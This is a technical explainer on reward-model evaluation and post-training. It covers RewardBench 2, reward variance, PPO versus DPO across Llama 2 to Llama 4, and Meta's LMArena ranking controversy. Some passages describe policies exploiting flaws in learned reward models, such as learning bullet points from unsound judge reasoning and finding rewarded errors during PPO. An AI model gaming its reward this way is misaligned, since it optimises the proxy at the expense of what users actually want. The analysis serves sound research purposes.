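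Models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. INF-ORM, the 70-billion-parameter model, fell from 95.0 to 76.5. Much of this drop may come from the format, which requires a model to pick the right response over three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that picks the right response in 90% of pairs would score it above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split most of RewardBench 2 into pairs, and RRM-32B got 88.5% of them right. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the same model at 70.1 on the full benchmark.

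### Whether the score predicts anything

Malik and colleagues first tested whether the score predicts results in best-of-n sampling. A fairly weak model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers used a weak model because stronger models' responses were mostly right already, so the choice of response made little difference. A team with a strong policy may therefore find the score less informative.

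They then used PPO to train the same Tülu model against 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The two columns of results below come from different sets of tests, so the columns can't be compared.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
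| Three deliberately bad ones, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu, trained only on Skywork's prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the published scores, the correlation between the benchmark and the PPO result is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models. It is positive only because of the three bad reward models. Without them it is about −0.72, so higher benchmark scores tended to go with worse policies. Among the nine matched reward models, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to the policy.

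Policy performance suffered most from a mismatch between the policy and the reward model's base model (the model its developers built it from). One reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.6, but its policy ended at 54.5, barely above where it started. Another, built on the policy's own starting model and trained on the same two preference collections, scored 68.0, and its policy reached 60.4. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu model were both built from the same pre-trained model, so even closely related models can be a bad match. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

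Other benchmarks would not have revealed the problem to the team either, because they ranked these reward models in much the same way. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own base model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading that reward model. They tested only one policy, so the penalty for a mismatch could be quite different with other policies.

### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

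*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a reward model's accuracy may not predict training results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them, mainly for responses that the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy answers a prompt in three ways, A, B and C, and almost never writes a fourth, D, which is gibberish. A is the best, followed by B, C and D. Two reward models, X and Y, give these invented scores:

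| Response | Policy's probability | X's score | Distance from X's average | Y's score | Distance from Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1.00 | +0.02 |
| B | 50% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| C | 25% | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| D | almost 0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.00 | −0.98 |

Both reward models rank all six pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 100%, and both use the whole range from 0 to 1. But Y uses nearly all of that range to separate D from the rest, which doesn't help train a policy that never writes D. The reward variance is the average squared distance from the average score, weighted by the policy's probabilities. It is 0.08 for X and 0.0002 for Y.

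In the simplest form of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, each step multiplies a response's probability by

e^(step size × probability × distance from the average)

and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With a step size of 1, a single step raises A's probability from 25% to 27.6% under X, but only to 25.1% under Y. Larger steps would speed Y up, but the KL penalty would still hold it back. With β at 0.1, the best possible policy gives A 96% of the time under X and 30% under Y.

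Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

if everything else stays the same. Y's variance is 400 times smaller, which raises this minimum about sevenfold. The limit applies to real quality as well as to the reward model's own score. In a simplified setting, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy far more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. And because the variance depends on what the policy tends to write, a reward model can suit one policy and not another.

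To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six reward models, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of true quality. Five of the six had learned from ArmoRM's labels on different mixtures of responses. They made the sixth by compressing ArmoRM's own scores without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. True quality rose significantly more slowly in training with this model than with the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one of the learned reward models even worked better than training with ArmoRM's original scores.

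After one pass, the gain in true quality had these correlations with the properties of the reward models:

- reward variance: 0.83
- accuracy on the policy's own responses: −0.28
- accuracy on other models' responses: −0.51
- an average of variance and accuracy: 0.94

The negative figures do not mean that accuracy is harmful, since there were only six reward models and one was built to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where policies trained against the learned reward models stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

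Another experiment used four public reward models and several policies, and the best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise accordingly.

Best-of-n sampling only requires the reward model to score the best response highest, by any margin, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This fits Malik's finding that the benchmark predicts best-of-n results well and PPO results badly. Low variance may also explain the trouble with the Llama-based reward models, but this is a guess.

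Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the mainstream method. GRPO draws several responses to a prompt and divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. For a group of A, B and C, that would make X and Y equivalent. But the rescaling does not adjust for how reliable the scores are. If Y's gap of 0.02 is noise, GRPO enlarges it until it counts as much as a real difference. If all the scores in a group are equal, the group provides no training signal for the policy.

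Accuracy also counts every ranking error equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that errors on responses the policy hardly ever produces have almost no effect on training, and that some errors even help. If the policy often produces a mediocre response, an accurate score can reinforce that response and delay progress to a better one, while a score that is too low steers the policy away from the mediocre one. Accuracy measures that account for these differences between errors usually predicted RLHF results better, though sometimes still weakly.

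### Labels, policies and users

Teams measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels to predict whether users will be better off with the model trained with it. This prediction assumes that the labels reflect what users want and that an accurate reward model will produce a good policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls a failure of the second assumption the "proxy gap."

The second assumption is also shaky. Lai and colleagues had leading language models judge pairs from RewardBench 2, where the right answer is mostly a matter of correctness, and from PPE-Preference, which records the choices of Chatbot Arena users, based only on first impressions. Gemini 3 Pro got 92.0% of the RewardBench 2 pairs right but matched only 62.7% of the users' choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on RewardBench 2 (90.1%) and much better on PPE-Preference (69.8%). Disagreement among users limits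 how often any judge can match their choices, but it can't explain why the two models ranked differently on the two benchmarks. A team has to decide which kind of label it cares about before it can say which judge is better.

### Reward models that write out their reasons

Most of the reward models described so far output only a score. A reasoning reward model first writes an assessment of the responses and then gives its verdict. These are some of the results that *Skill-RM* lists for published models in 2026:

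| Reward model | Output | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version (8B) | Score only | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | Score only | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Auto-Rubric (32B) | Verdict based on a rubric | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| RationaleRM (30B) | Reasons, then verdict | not listed | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| RRM-32B | Reasons, then verdict | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
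| RM-R1 (32B) | Reasons, then verdict | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |

An 8-billion-parameter model that generates no text leads on two of the three benchmarks. A version trained on 40 million preference pairs scores 96.0 on RM-Bench, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). But RM-Bench reuses prompts from the first RewardBench, so its highest scores deserve some suspicion. The 8-billion-parameter model is also weak at precise instruction following, where it scores only 66.3% in RewardBench 2.

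Written reasoning seems to help most when judging a response requires working through a problem. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that score-only models did best on long responses overall, but most of them got only about 70% on mathematical reasoning, where models that write text did better.

The reasoning takes much more computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a 32-billion-parameter model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes another 1,000 needs about eight times as much as an 8-billion-parameter model that only reads the first 1,000. The wait grows even more, because a model writes its tokens one after another. The reasoning models that Lai and colleagues tested also compare two responses at a time. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgements, while a score-only model needs eight scores. For their own training runs, Lai and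 colleagues wanted a model to check the reward model's reasons, but Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to call that often, so they used an open model.

Some developers save compute by having the reward model reason selectively. In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), the model produces five answers in parallel and writes out full reasoning only if they disagree too much. Comparing the answers adds less than 5% to the time for one generation, but producing all five also takes extra compute.

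The reasons a reward model gives for its judgments can also reveal flaws that its accuracy doesn't show. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B, a general model used as a judge. The two models scored 88.5% and 87.9% respectively on pairs from RewardBench 2, and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. But when the researchers trained the same policy against each model, it kept improving with Qwen3-14B, while its test results collapsed with RRM-32B.

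On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. For example, when a user says their presentation went badly, a judge may correctly choose the sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge would learn to write bullet points.

Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the policy's results. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they counted a verdict as right only if its reasons were also sound. They trained only a handful of policies, several of them with reward models of their own design, so 0.92 is probably too high. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them, so its own near-perfect score on this measure is unsurprising. The researchers did check its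 judgements against people's.

### What to check before training

RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 30 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter one, so there is little reason to skip it. For best-of-n, a team can rely largely on the scores in the domains it needs. For example, the maths score was a good guide to results in both maths and coding. For PPO, the benchmark is useful for ruling out bad candidates, but a few extra points are not worth much effort. It is safer to build the reward model from the same model family as the policy and train it on similar prompts.

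The next test should use the policy's own responses. The team could take a few hundred training prompts, draw ten responses to each and have people label some of the pairs. These labels can be used to measure the reward model's accuracy on the text it will judge. The same responses show whether its scores are spread out or bunched together, once the team has put all the candidate reward models on a common scale. A wide spread doesn't help if the scores are inaccurate, as RM-Gemma-2B showed. If the reward model writes reasons, someone should read a sample of them, including those behind correct verdicts.

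These checks can't replace a short training run with each of the two or three best candidates, after which people compare the resulting policies. The reward curve isn't enough to choose between them, because in Lai's experiment it rose steadily in both runs, including the one in which the policy collapsed.

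## Llama 2 to Llama 4: choosing between PPO and DPO

A team with a good reward model still has to decide whether to train the policy with it or directly on the preference pairs. Meta has published its methods for three generations of Llama models, and they differ each time. For Llama 2, Meta used rejection sampling and later added PPO (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). For Llama 3, it kept rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta's blog post *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning (training on responses the model has just generated), then light DPO.

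| | Llama 2, July 2023 | Llama 3, July 2024 | Llama 4, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT data | 27,540 examples written by annotators | Mostly written by models, including over 2.7 million coding examples | More than half removed as too easy (95% for the largest model) |
| Preference data | 1,418,091 comparisons, plus public datasets | Shares only: 82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, 5% multilingual | No figures |
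| Method | Rejection sampling, with PPO added late | Rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | Light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO |
| Rounds | Five versions | Six | Training alternates with filtering of prompts |

### Llama 2: two reward models, then PPO

Meta began Llama 2's SFT with public data, but got better results after replacing millions of those examples with a few thousand from its own vendors. The researchers then compared 180 human-written examples with the SFT model's answers and found the model's were often as good, so they stopped buying written examples and put more of the annotation effort into comparisons.

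Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was. New comparisons arrived every week. Before each new round of tuning, the researchers had annotators compare responses from the latest models to keep the reward models accurate.

For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since a single model might struggle when the two conflict. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model matched 63.2% of annotators' choices and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was much smaller on the safety test, where the safety model matched 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Both did far better when annotators had strong preferences, each scoring over 80% on its own test for pairs where one response was "significantly better".

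During PPO, the researchers switched between the two scores instead of adding them up:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward came from the safety score.
- Otherwise, it came from the helpfulness score.

Suppose a response scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety. An average would give it 0.53, but Meta's rule gives it 0.10, so helpfulness can't offset such a low safety score. The rule still depends on the safety model giving unsafe responses low scores. On Meta's test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

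The first versions used rejection sampling alone. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidate responses, and the smaller models trained on the best of these. At first, each version trained only on samples from the version before it. By the third version, the model had become worse at writing rhyming poems, which the researchers noticed by reading its output. They fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

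After the fourth version of Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues ran PPO on top of rejection sampling. They say the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling generates many responses to a prompt before the model changes, while PPO generates one response per prompt but updates the model after each batch, so later responses come from an improved policy. Repeating rejection sampling with each new version makes the two methods more alike.

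Three raters per prompt then compared the finished model with competing models on about 4,000 prompts. Its largest version beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on 31.5%. These ratings are better evidence of how people react to the model than a benchmark score, but the raters were not users with tasks of their own, and the prompts included no coding or reasoning. The comparison with ChatGPT also can't show how much of the result was due to PPO.

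### What PPO adds to the work

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 implementation details that affect the result. Some are specific to PPO, but others concern the data or SFT, so a team using DPO faces them too.

PPO takes a lot of memory because it holds three or four models at once. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, so four models of that size need 560 gigabytes, plus the additional memory used for training. Even with 6.9-billion-parameter models on machines with eight H100 GPUs, Huang and colleagues had to move the starting model and the reward model into ordinary computer memory.

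Generating responses throughout training also takes time. Each PPO iteration on Llama 2's largest model took about 330 seconds, and Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations, or 18 to 37 hours in total. Meta had split the model's weights across many GPUs, which worked well for updating the model but made generation about 20 times slower until the engineers gathered the weights on each machine before generating.

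The value model, which estimates the expected score, usually needs training too. If its estimate is too high, say 1.5, and a good response scores 1.2, PPO makes that response less likely. A team therefore has to watch for errors in the value model as well as the reward model.

Finally, PPO has many settings, and small mistakes with them can spoil a run. Llama 2's developers used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, rescaled the reward scores for stability, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. One example from Huang is dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a model during training. PPO limits each update using the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. Before any update, this ratio should be exactly 1, but with dropout on, the two calculations use different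 parts of the model and give different results. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason.

These problems are manageable on a small task such as summarization. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO, without tuning it, and their two larger models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. But GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, and short summaries are much easier to generate and grade than a chatbot's answers.

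### How DPO avoids the reward model

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as PPO. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, π₀(y) the starting model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Now take the policy π* from the earlier discussion of β, which reweights the starting probabilities by score:

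π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the rescaling factor, which depends on the prompt but is the same for every response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the best possible policy.

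The equation for r(y) also works in reverse, because it gives the reward for any response in terms of the best policy's probabilities. Nobody can calculate Z, which would require adding up every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt, and there β ln Z cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(π*(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π*(B)/π₀(B))]

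The last step is to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy in training in place of π*. If a is the log-ratio ln(π/π₀) for the chosen response and b is the log-ratio for the rejected one, then

P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred)

Suppose β is 0.1, a is +2 and b is −3. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. Multiplying the difference of 5 by β gives 0.5, so the preference probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Training will keep pushing a and b apart. With β at 1, the probability would be 0.993 and the pair would have almost no further effect on training.

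The factor of 7.4 applies to the response as a whole. Responses in Llama 3's preference data averaged 284 tokens. Spread evenly over that many tokens, the change makes each one only 0.7% more likely.

### What the loss does not control

The loss depends only on a − b. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also differ by 5 and give the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen response is now about a third as likely as at the start. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the pair contains no information about their quality.

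*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates the danger with an example that has three possible responses, the third of which the starting model never writes. The preference data is a single pair in which the first response is preferred to the second. DPO can minimise its loss with a policy that writes the first response 10% of the time, the second never, and the third 90% of the time. PPO would learn to write the first response every time. It can't learn to write the third because its KL penalty applies to every response the policy writes, and the penalty is infinite for a response the starting model never writes.

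The derivation is still correct, but it assumes that the policy reaches the true optimum. The preference pairs can determine that optimum only if they cover enough of the possible responses, and real datasets usually have two or three responses per prompt. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also treats the two methods as equivalent only under certain conditions, and proposes a modified loss. When used to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, this loss beat DPO by about half a point on AlpacaEval 2 (25.15% against 24.60%) and by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use language models as judges, so the results don't show whether users would notice the difference.

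### Llama 3: six rounds of DPO

Meta gives two reasons for dropping PPO in Llama 3. It wanted to keep post-training simple because more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. It also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. IFEval uses programs to check whether a response obeys rules such as a word limit, so it measures only a small part of what makes an assistant pleasant to use.

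The recipe was simpler than PPO but still had many steps. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons and trained a reward model on all the preference data gathered so far. For rejection sampling, the best recent model generated between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt. Meta trained the pre-trained model on the best responses and other examples, then applied DPO, and averaged the weights of models from different runs.

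Llama 3 still needed a reward model and many generated responses, but Meta avoided running generation, scoring and training together in one loop. When generation and training are separate jobs, engineers can speed up each one and inspect the selected responses before training a model on them.

Meta also had to modify DPO. It left formatting tokens out of the loss because they appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so DPO would push their probability both up and down. Including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Meta also added an ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, weighted at 0.2, partly to stop that response's probability from falling, which is the weakness described in the previous section.

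Llama 3's reward model learned from all the rounds of comparisons, but DPO used only the newest batches, so its pairs were closer to what the current policy would write. According to studies that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reviews, DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO, and its performance drops more when the data differs from what the original model learned from. Pairs drawn from the current policy help, though relying on them too heavily can destabilise training. Llama 3's schedule gave DPO some of the fresh data that PPO generates automatically as it trains.

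For both reward modelling and DPO, Meta kept only pairs in which annotators thought one response "better" or "significantly better". This removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove the subtle preferences that distinguish a good writing style from an acceptable one. In early rounds, Meta also found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data, so it wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. A team choosing between PPO and DPO should probably check its data for such faults of tone first, because either algorithm will learn them.

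### The same data under both methods

Meta based its preference for DPO on its own models and data. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained one SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, with each method on each of five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 examples. For PPO, they trained a reward model on each dataset and used the prompts from that dataset. They ran 11 benchmarks and averaged the results over six categories. The SFT model scored 56.8 before this training.

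| Preference data | Source of the judgements | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Public website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Users of the site | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language models, scoring each quality separately | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. Its largest gains were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness. PPO-trained models were much more likely to work through maths problems step by step without being shown examples, which may explain the gain in reasoning. With UltraFeedback, the PPO model scored at least as well as the starting model in all six categories, so the benchmark losses seen in InstructGPT are not inevitable.

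The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. With DPO, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Training on the best dataset improved on the SFT model by 4.2 points, and switching from DPO to PPO on that dataset added another 1.2. HelpSteer, with 9,270 examples, did about as well as HH-RLHF, with 158,530 (58.0 and 58.1).

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, summarises this study as finding an 8% improvement from better data and 2.5% from PPO. Better data did help more than PPO, but the ratio is misleading because the 8% is the largest gain over the SFT model in instruction following and truthfulness, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest advantage over DPO in maths.

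A larger reward model took more compute and helped mainly with maths. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, both trained on UltraFeedback, raised PPO's score on a set of school maths problems from 53 to 58, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

These are all benchmark results, and their average is a poor guide to which model people enjoy using. The Chatbot Arena data records which answers real users chose, yet models trained on it had the lowest averages. Most of the drop was in safety, where DPO on the 2024 version of the data cut the score from 91.8 to 58.1, while instruction following improved from 44.2 to 50.7. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers, though a developer still has good reason to reject a model that gives them.

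The other well-known comparison from 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, also favoured PPO when carefully tuned, according to the review. Ivison and colleagues describe earlier comparisons as mostly limited to narrow domains, true rewards or small synthetic settings. Those comparisons therefore help show what an algorithm can do with a reliable reward, but are less useful for predicting how it will handle qualities such as the tone of an email.

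### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer results have not produced a clear winner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares several algorithms on small models, with scores averaged over eight kinds of task:

| Model | Before training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 |

PPO produced the higher average score on one model and DPO on the other. In each case, the other method lowered the model's average from its starting point. Role-play scores fell under both methods on both models, by 0.10 to 0.55 points. The differences are small enough that another run might change some of them, and they give little support to a general rule that either method is better for conversation.

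Variants of DPO are no more predictable. SimPO, which drops the starting model from the loss and adjusts for length, had the highest average on Llama-3.2-3B (6.62) and the lowest on SmolLM-3B (4.59). ORPO, which also drops the starting model, scored only 2.12 on the Llama model but matched DPO on SmolLM. The review's claim that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO therefore looks too strong.

Open recipes provide another kind of evidence, because their developers had to choose a method and release the result. Ivison and colleagues had recommended PPO with a large reward model. But the Allen Institute for AI, where several of them worked, used DPO for the preference stage of both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and saved reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers. Lambert, who worked on both the comparison and the later models, presents Tülu 3 in his textbook as one of three standard recipes,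 alongside InstructGPT and DeepSeek R1. These choices suggest that PPO's advantage of about a point was not enough to make it the obvious choice for preference data, though they don't prove that DPO gives better answers.

### Llama 4: reinforcement learning returns

By Llama 4, Meta had found that heavy SFT and DPO could constrain the model too tightly, which limited exploration during online reinforcement learning and reduced accuracy in reasoning, coding and maths. It used Llama models to judge the difficulty of its data, removed more than half as too easy, and did light SFT on the rest. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly filtered the prompts to keep only those of medium or high difficulty.

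Easy prompts waste computation in methods such as GRPO, which get no training signal from a group of answers that all score the same. If a model answers a prompt correctly 99% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be correct 92% of the time. All eight will have the same result less than 1% of the time if the model is right only half the time. A similar problem arises even on harder prompts when SFT has trained the model to give almost identical answers.

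Meta did not name the algorithm, so Llama 4 may not have returned to PPO, but the engineering burden did return. For its largest model, Meta built a system that spread the different models across separate GPUs and ran generation and training asynchronously. Meta reports a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency over previous generations.

Llama 4's post-training ended with DPO, to fix remaining problems with response quality and to balance intelligence with conversational ability. This order seems to conflict with the finding in Olmo 3 that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after SFT. The two could be compatible if a moderate amount of DPO gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, while too much leaves the model with too little variety to explore. The Olmo result is more reliable because its developers compared the two starting points. Meta reports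 a "step change in performance" from harder prompts but gives no comparison that isolates the effect of the order of the stages. Its evidence is mostly benchmark scores, plus a high leaderboard ranking for an experimental chat version.

### When the extra work pays off

DPO is most attractive when the goal is a better style and the team has good, varied preference pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts the training cost of PPO at four to eight times that of DPO, so a team could try DPO on at least four different datasets for the cost of one PPO run. In Ivison's study, the choice of dataset changed the average by up to 9.5 points. The team could also spend the savings on new comparisons, which Meta collected in each round of Llama 3. Cheaper runs also leave more time to read the responses, which is how Meta found the missing rhymes.

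Online reinforcement learning is most useful when the data lacks good responses but a reliable reward can recognise them. If a model solves a hard problem 3% of the time and every response in the preference pairs is wrong, DPO can only teach it to prefer one wrong answer to another. In 32 fresh attempts, the model has a 62% chance of finding at least one correct solution, and training can then make that solution more likely. Rejection sampling can find it too, but online training repeats the search with a slightly better model after every update. The gains in coding and reasoning in Ivison's study fit this explanation, as does Meta's decision to bring reinforcement learning back for those subjects.

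That argument is weaker for open-ended conversation, where the reward usually comes from a learned model. Exploration also helps the policy find responses that this model overrates. DPO can over-optimise too, but PPO and similar methods generate new responses throughout training, so they can keep finding new errors in the reward model to exploit.

A team with many users could test whether PPO is worth the extra work for their product by training two models from the same SFT model and preference data, one with PPO and one with DPO, and comparing them in an A/B test. Neither Meta's stated reasons nor the controlled comparisons are based on such a test. Until a team has run one, DPO is the sensible default for preferences about style, and online reinforcement learning is better kept for tasks where the reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

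## Llama 4 on LMArena: a high ranking and a different released model

Meta reported a high ranking for Llama 4 on LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and took the name Arena in early 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one or for a tie. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025 people were using the resulting scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

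### From votes to a rating

LMArena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, much as developers do when they train a reward model. The difference is that each language model gets one score, instead of each response. LMArena then stretches the scale so that, for a gap of D points,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If model A has a rating of 1417 and model B has 1317, the formula gives A a 64% chance of winning. So a model with a 100-point lead, which looks large on the leaderboard, still loses about one comparison in three. A model with a 17-point lead wins 52% of the time, an advantage few users would notice.

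### What Meta submitted and what it released

On 5 April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put that version second on the leaderboard. Meta released a different version for public download the same day and did not explain in the announcement how the two differed.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than it did elsewhere, even when they followed Meta's recommended set-up. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Lambert called the results "fake" and objected that Meta had not released the model behind its flagship score. Meta also faced a more serious rumour, that it had trained Llama 4 on the test sets used to evaluate it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, responded that "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (AI News, *Meta Denies Llama 4 AI Benchmark Cheating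 Allegations*).

LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison reproduced on his blog. LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. It published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, promised to add the downloadable version, and updated its policies to require fair and reproducible evaluations.

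Voters might have liked the experimental version for its style. According to The Decoder (2025), it consistently wrote longer responses with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the released version as more concise and without the expressive, emoji-filled style. In an extreme example from Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, the experimental version responded to a question about what time it was with bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

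A few days later, the released version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were all months older. The Decoder, which reported the ranking, cautioned that the gaps between scores are often small.

Meta said that it experiments with many custom versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, despite its headline, that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. That is a fair defence of the submission, but a much weaker one of the announcement, which used the unreleased version's score to advertise the "performance to cost ratio" of the Maverick that people could download.

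In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise scores. Neither account supports the rumour about test sets. Switching models between benchmarks also misleads buyers, but it is a different offence, so Al-Dahle's denial and LeCun's admission can both be true.

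### Picking the best of many versions

Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. A developer could test many versions under code names, then publish the score of whichever did best.

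The counts are approximate because the researchers identified anonymous models largely by asking each one who made it. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had submitted its own models to the site. They began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

Reporting only the best score from several versions raises the reported score, even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose every version deserves a rating of 1400, but luck in the votes gives each one 1390 or 1410 with equal probability. A developer that tests one version gets 1400 on average, while a developer that tests two and keeps the better score gets 1410 three times out of four, for an average of 1405.

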